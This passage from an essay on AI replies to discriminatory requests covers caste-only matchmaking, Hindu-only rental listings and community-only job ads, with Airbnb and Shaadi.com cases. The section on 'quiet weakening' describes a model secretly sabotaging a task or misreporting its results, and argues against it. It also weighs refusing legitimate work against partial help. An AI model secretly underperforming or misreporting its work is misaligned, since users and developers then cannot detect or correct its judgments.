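| Help as asked | Writes "vegetarian Hindu families only" | The landlord gets what he wanted, with no lecture | Muslim families lose the flat |
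| Help and state the law | Writes it and explains any legal risk | He can avoid a penalty he didn't know about | The exclusion goes ahead, and the model may get the law wrong |
| Ask a question | Asks where the flat is, or whether he is worried about meat in the kitchen | The model doesn't have to guess | It takes time, may feel like an interrogation and invites a false answer |
| Restate the concern | Writes "no cooking meat in the flat" | Protects the kitchen and lets a Muslim couple apply | Won't satisfy him if his concern is religion |
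| Widen the search | Writes it, but suggests dropping "Hindu" to reach more tenants | Leaves the choice to him | Changes nothing if he says no, and becomes nagging if repeated |
| Leave out the exclusion | Describes the flat, omits "Hindu families only" and says so | He gets most of the help without the model writing the exclusion | He can type the words back in |
| Decline openly | Writes nothing and says why | Keeps the model out of it | He loses help with the legitimate parts too |

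A model can combine these replies, for example by leaving out "Hindu" and suggesting a rule about the kitchen. Refusing to write the listing at all protects Muslim tenants no better than leaving out the exclusion. Refusal makes more sense when the request has no legitimate part to help with, such as when the landlord asks the model to pick out the Muslim names from 200 applications.

Stating the law is most useful to someone who is honestly mistaken about it, like the Brooklyn landlord who has heard that small owners are exempt. In Mumbai, a warning that the listing "may be illegal" would mislead, because the listing is probably lawful. The model should instead warn that turning a tenant away on the ground of untouchability is a crime.

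OpenAI wants its models to notice when an action depends on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. But a question is worth the user's time only if the answer could change the reply. If a model will leave out "Hindu" whatever the landlord's reasons, it shouldn't ask for them.

### Replacing the group with the concern

The kitchen rule states the landlord's concern instead of naming a group, and the same approach can work for the other requests. The Pune family may care about fasts, festivals and living with parents, so a model can write "keeps a vegetarian home and observes the main fasts". The shop owner may worry about trusting a stranger with the till, so the model can list "two references from earlier employers" as a requirement.

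The new wording has to describe something a person outside the group could do or agree to. "Good family background", which is code for caste in Kolkata, fails this test. Language is a borderline case. A shop whose customers speak Gujarati needs an assistant who speaks it, but if the customers all speak Marathi, requiring Gujarati may just be a way to select one community.

Airbnb has given its hosts similar advice. In an older set of answers to hosts' questions, it told people whose homes were hard to reach not to rule out elderly guests. It advised them instead to mention that the home was a treehouse or had no lift, and to let guests judge for themselves.

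If the landlord rejects the kitchen rule, the model still has to help him exclude Muslims or not.

### Why quiet weakening is the worst reply

A model could also pretend to help. It might drop "Hindu families only" without telling the user, write a listing so dull that nobody answers, or tell the Pune family that it found three suitable Brahmin engineers when it found twelve.

If a model secretly does a task badly instead of openly refusing, the user can't correct the model's mistakes in judgment. Suppose it wrongly objects to a religious charity's lawful housing rule. An open refusal lets the charity explain the rule or go elsewhere, while secret sabotage leaves it with a defective notice. The developer can't easily find the mistake either, because the conversation looks like a success. And a family that discovers the model deliberately did poor work on a request involving caste has reason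 to doubt everything else it has done for them, including work unrelated to caste.

The people the user wants to exclude gain little in return. A Muslim couple who answer the altered listing may cross the city only for the landlord to turn them away. This can also happen when the model is open about the omission, but then the landlord has at least had a chance to reconsider or settle for a kitchen rule.

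The best argument for quiet interference is that it might work. *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends* (Lefkowitz, 2018) describes an experiment in which OkCupid told users they were "highly compatible" with people its algorithm considered bad matches. Those users were more likely to have successful interactions than they would have been without the lie. A model that lied to families about caste might likewise lead to some happy marriages. But it would manipulate people in one of the most important decisions of their lives, and openly offering a second list might achieve part of the same result.

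In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI also favours openness. It wants a model that can't fulfil an instruction to say so explicitly and then attempt the rest, or refuse if there is no way to proceed.

### What happened when platforms intervened

Matchmaking and rental websites faced these choices long before chatbots did. In June 2020, two users of Shaadi.com petitioned against its skin-tone filter, which had options such as "fair" and "wheatish". A company representative had told one of them that most parents required the filter, but the company removed it overnight after the petition gained support, according to The Swaddle's *Shaadi.com removes skin tone search filter*.

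Shaadi.com said it had decided years earlier to drop the skin colour filter from searches and had missed this remnant (Campaign Asia, *Shaadi.com removes skin colour 'filter' after petition*). Thomas reported in the newspaper Eastern Eye that the company also said the filter didn't work and that searches showed people of every skin tone. If so, users had been choosing a setting that did nothing, and removing it can't have changed anyone's matches. The episode suggests that a company can drop a filter its customers supposedly demand, but it provides no evidence about the effect on marriages.

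Shaadi.com kept its caste filter. Earlier in 2020, the Sunday Times had reported that a Brahmin's profile on the site received no Scheduled Caste matches unless the user widened the preferences to all other castes. The Covai Post (2020) quotes the company's reply that it was "not in violation of any act", and The Tribune's *Indian matrimonial site under fire in UK over caste based discrimination* reports that the company considered its "community" setting non-discriminatory.

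The British barrister Chris Milsom argues in Global Dating Insights' *Shaadi.com accused of caste discrimination in algorithms* that sites that force users to state their caste either discriminate themselves or knowingly help users discriminate. A defender of the custom replied in Asian Voice's *Caste continues to divide British Asians* that a Catholic who prefers to marry a Catholic isn't discriminating against Anglicans. This reply defends the family's choice, but Milsom was criticising the business. Britain's Equality Act applies to companies that serve the public but not to families, so an operator may be at more legal risk than its users. The press reports contain a legal opinion and a denial but no court ruling.

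*Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017) found that Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names than identical guests with distinctively white names. Airbnb has since tried several remedies and published some results.

One remedy is a worldwide rule. Airbnb's *Nondiscrimination Policy*, last updated in March 2026, forbids hosts from turning guests away because of their religion, ethnicity or caste, or stating a preference for one type of guest. Hosts may make such a distinction if local law requires it, but otherwise the policy applies. An older version, still posted in English on Airbnb's Latvian site as *Nediskriminācijas politika*, also allowed distinctions that local law merely permits. The change matters in India, where the law probably permits the landlord to insist on Hindus but doesn't require it. If he offered his flat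 for short stays on Airbnb today and accepted only Hindus, he would break the company's rule. Hosts who share a kitchen with their guests may choose them by gender, but even they may not choose by religion.

A rule may change little by itself. For *No Room at the Inn* (2020), researchers sent 3,847 requests to Airbnb hosts, some from travellers who said they had a disability such as blindness or a spinal cord injury. Hosts were less likely to approve these travellers, and their responses didn't change significantly after Airbnb made everyone agree to a nondiscrimination policy.

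Airbnb's changes to its booking process also had mixed results. Since 2018, hosts have seen a guest's photo only after accepting the booking. Airbnb reported in 2022 that this removed about a fifth of the gap between Black and white guests' booking success rates. Later changes let more guests use Instant Book, which doesn't require the host's approval, and made pending requests harder for hosts to overlook.

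Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that in the United States, guests whom Airbnb classed as Black completed 91.4% of attempted bookings in 2021 and 94.8% in 2023, while the rate for white guests rose from 94.1% to 96.2%. The gap fell from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4, but the relative improvement was smaller. Black guests' attempts failed about 46% more often than white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and about 37% more often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement.

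Some researchers think hiding information is a mistake. WashU's *Study: How new Airbnb nondiscrimination policy may be worse* describes two experiments with more than 1,200 hosts in three American cities. Hosts were 19% less likely to accept guests with African-American names, but the gap disappeared once a guest had one review. Even a negative review had this effect, with hosts accepting 58.2% of guests with white-sounding names and 57.4% of those with African-American names. These hosts seem to have used race to guess how a stranger would behave, and stopped when they had better information. References might change the shop owner's mind if he prefers his own community for the same reason, but they wouldn't help an applicant he rejects on principle.

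Hutson, Taft and colleagues (2018), in *Debiasing Desire*, argue that dating platforms can change patterns of exclusion without overriding users' decisions. Lefkowitz summarises their proposals, which include letting users search by traits other than race, posting messages that encourage inclusion, and writing algorithms that don't match people by race. One of their examples is 9Monsters, a Japanese gay dating app that sorts its users into nine types of fictional monster.

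*An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms* (Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph, 2021) simulates a dating site to test some of these ideas. The simulated users filter profiles by the trait that matters most to them, exchange messages, and either form lasting couples or give up. Their preferences change with experience and with the norms around them.

When the researchers removed the race filter, the share of lasting couples who were interracial rose from 10.5% to 18.3%, but the total number of couples fell by almost 20%. For every 1,000 couples before the change, there would be roughly 800 afterwards, with about 40 more interracial couples and about 240 fewer same-race ones.

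A milder change kept the filter but also showed people who had left their race blank. It raised the interracial share by 3.4 points and reduced users' satisfaction much less. Removing the race filter worked less well when other traits signalled race, which is a serious problem for caste, since a surname can reveal it. The simulation also included only two races and left out parents, so we can't use its figures to predict what would happen in Pune.

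*Not Just a Preference* (Ma and Gajos, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,907 Americans used a mock dating site to choose between Black and white profiles that matched their stated interests equally well. The researchers scored each participant from −1 (always favours the Black profile) to 1 (always favours the white one). Participants who said race didn't matter to them still averaged 0.043 when the photo came first, but 0.012 when they read the profile's answers before seeing the photo and name. Those who said race did matter averaged 0.23, and changing the order had no significant effect on them.

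A model might therefore help a family with no firm view about caste by describing each match's work and habits before his surname. This would probably do little for a family that had asked for only Brahmins.

### When the model doesn't know where the flat is

For listings and job advertisements, the relevant location is usually that of the flat or the job. A landlord in Brooklyn may own a flat in Mumbai, so the model should ask where the flat is rather than where the user is.

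Language is a weak clue to where a user lives. A message in Marathi suggests where the user's family comes from, but not where they live now, and a message in English shows almost nothing about either. Of the Shaadi.com profiles that Rajadesingan and colleagues collected, 99.2% were in English. For a rental listing, currency is better evidence because landlords usually quote rent in local money, though several countries besides India use rupees. A named street or district is better still, unless the user is lying.

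A developer that wants its model to follow local law can compare the costs of guessing wrong. Wrongly including "Hindu families only" produces an illegal advertisement, while wrongly leaving it out costs a landlord in Mumbai the few seconds it takes to add the words himself. If *p* is the chance that the listing is unlawful where the flat is, the expected costs are

including the exclusion = *p* × cost of an unlawful listing

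leaving it out = (1 − *p*) × cost of an unnecessary omission

Suppose an unlawful listing is nine times as bad as an unnecessary omission, and asking a question is a fifth as bad as the omission. The numbers here are invented.

| Clues | *p* | Cost of including | Cost of leaving out | Cost of asking | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent in rupees, a Mumbai district | 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.2 | Include it |
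| English, no price or place | 40% | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Ask |
| Rent in dollars, a Brooklyn street | 99% | 8.91 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Leave it out |

This calculation ignores the Muslim couple in Mumbai, who lose the flat whether or not the law protects them. A developer that counts their loss has to include it in every row as a harm of stating the exclusion. If it considers that loss worse than the landlord's inconvenience, leaving out the exclusion is right everywhere, and the model has no reason to ask about location. Location also matters little for a same-caste shortlist, but there it is because the family's choice is lawful almost everywhere.

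Users can get around a rule that depends on location by lying about where they are. Once landlords learn that "the flat is in Mumbai" gets them the wording they want, some landlords in Brooklyn will make the same claim. The model can make the lie less useful by putting the Mumbai address and the rent in rupees into the listing, so that a dishonest landlord has to rewrite it. This doesn't work when the landlord asks the model to rank applicants, because the ranking is equally useful anywhere.

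Location is an even worse guide to custom. A model that treated caste as normal in India and shocking in America would help a family in Gujarat with a lawful request but refuse the same request from their cousins in New Jersey. Yet Indians in the United States were less open to other castes than those in India. The model would also fail a couple in Pune who reject caste if it assumed from their address that they wanted a match from their own caste. A model can use location to work out which law applies, but it should learn a family's customs from what the family says.

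### Replies to the running cases

The replies below come from two imaginary policies. A helper-minded model does what the user asks unless the request is unlawful, and may add one useful fact or suggestion. A restriction-minded model won't help anyone select people by caste, or exclude them from homes or jobs by religion or ethnicity, regardless of local law. It lets people decide for themselves whether religion matters in choosing a spouse.

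| Case | Helper-minded reply | Restriction-minded reply |
|---|---|---|
| Same-caste shortlist, Pune | "Nine of the 40 profiles match on caste, age and education. Four more match on everything but caste. I've left those out, but can add them if you or your daughter would like to see them." | "I don't sort people by caste, so I've ranked all 40 on the other things you mentioned: a degree, a job in Pune and a vegetarian home. Whom you contact is up to you." |
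| Listing, Mumbai | "Two-bedroom flat in Andheri, ₹60,000 a month. Vegetarian Hindu families only. (If you're worried about the kitchen, 'no cooking meat' would bring more enquiries.)" | "Two-bedroom flat in Andheri, ₹60,000 a month. No cooking meat in the flat. (I've left out 'Hindu families only' because it excludes people by religion, and made 'vegetarian' a kitchen rule.)" |
| Job advertisement, India | "Full-time shop assistant wanted. Applicants from our community only. (Rejecting a Dalit on the ground of untouchability is a crime in India, even for a small shop.)" | "Full-time shop assistant wanted. Please bring two references. (I've left out the community requirement. References should help you find someone you can trust.)" |
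| Same listing, Brooklyn | "Two-bedroom apartment, $3,200 a month. No cooking meat. (I've left out 'Hindu families only' because US law forbids advertising a religious preference, even for small landlords.)" | "Two-bedroom apartment, $3,200 a month. No cooking meat. (I've left out 'Hindu families only' because it excludes people by religion. It would also be illegal to publish.)" |
| Parsi housing trust, India | "The trust's flats are for Parsis. To apply, send proof of eligibility and income by 31 March." | "I can't write a notice that limits housing to one community. I can help with the application form and the repairs policy." |
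| Tiny diaspora seeking spouses | "Here's a message to the congregations abroad, saying that you hope to marry within the faith. Would you consider someone who wanted to join it?" | The same message |

The two models' responses to the Pune request overlap more than the table suggests. Both would write the daughter's profile, and both would let the family see the four men who match on everything but caste. The law is unlikely to change either model's answer. The helper-minded model should reconsider its answer if the daughter says she doesn't care about caste. A developer might stop even a helper-minded model from guessing the caste of men who left it off their profiles.

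The two Mumbai listings become identical if the landlord accepts the kitchen rule, which is a good reason to suggest it early. A new Indian law against religious exclusion would also lead the two models to respond the same way. The stage of involvement matters too, because a developer that lets its model draft the listing might not let an agent send rejections to Muslim applicants. If the landlord were looking for a lodger to share his own home, a developer that favors restrictions might allow him more choice, as British law does.

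The right response to the shop owner depends most on his group's position and on the law. If he is a Dalit who hires Dalits because other employers won't, a developer that favors restrictions but protects vulnerable groups might let its model write "Dalit applicants especially welcome". If he moves to London, where the law is different, even a model that leans toward helping has to drop the community requirement.

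In Brooklyn the two models write the same listing for different reasons. The helper-minded model would include the exclusion if the law allowed it, and might do so for a woman who wanted a flatmate of her own faith. The restriction-minded model's main reason for leaving it out would still apply if the law changed.

The two policies differ most in the case of the Parsi trust. Leaving the Parsi-only condition out of the notice would be a poor compromise, because other people would apply for flats that the trust's rules don't let them have. The restriction-minded model would do better to say openly that it won't write the condition. If its developer exempted small, vulnerable communities, the model would write the same notice as the helper-minded model. That exemption shouldn't automatically cover a letter evicting a woman for marrying outside the community.

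Both models help the tiny diaspora because the request concerns marriage and religion. The two would answer differently from each other if the same congregations asked for a job advertisement open only to believers. Including converts would widen the search, but the suggestion may offend a community that doesn't accept them, so the model should make it only once.

### A matrimonial site with a built-in caste filter

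On a matrimonial site, the operator may apply a caste filter before any family asks for one. What the model should say depends on who chose the filter and whether users can see it.

If users turn on the caste filter themselves, the case is similar to the Pune family's. The model inclined to help applies the filter, and the one inclined to restrict replies, "I don't match by caste, but I can rank these profiles by everything else you've told me."

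If the operator has switched the filter on by default, the model can't assume that a user wants it. Even a model inclined to help should reply, "You're seeing only your own community because that's the site's default. Would you like to include others?" Shaadi.com used such a default when Rajadesingan and colleagues collected their data, and the form's only alternative was to say that caste didn't matter. A family willing to consider two or three other castes couldn't say so on the form, but a model could ask them.

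A hidden filter that users can't turn off is hard to defend under either policy. The family may think they are seeing every suitable man. The Dalit engineer may also be paying for a membership while the operator keeps his profile out of most searches. A developer who favors helping should object on behalf of both, because a policy of giving users what they want can't justify a restriction they never chose.

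OpenAI gives operators broad latitude, trusting that those who restrict users too much will lose business to competitors. That works only if users notice the restrictions and mind them. If a matchmaking service filters by caste, a Brahmin family who like their matches have no reason to leave, and an engineer whom the filter excludes can't tell whether the filter or bad luck is the reason for getting few matches.

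Telling users about an omission is also harder when an operator's software puts the model's answer straight into a web page. If a model writes 1,000 finished listings for a property portal, tenants could see a note such as "I've left out 'Hindu families only'" instead of the landlord seeing it. The operator would need to give the model a separate field for such notes and show them to the landlord. Otherwise, the partial help is no longer open, because the landlord isn't told that his listing was changed.

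A matrimonial site may keep sorting people by caste even after it removes its caste filter. As Sen explains in her article for CRFR, a research centre on families, many of these sites recommend profiles similar to those a user has already looked at. If a Brahmin family mostly open Brahmin profiles, the site may go on showing them Brahmins without using the word "caste". To avoid this, an operator would have to check whom its recommendations leave out as well as which filters it offers.
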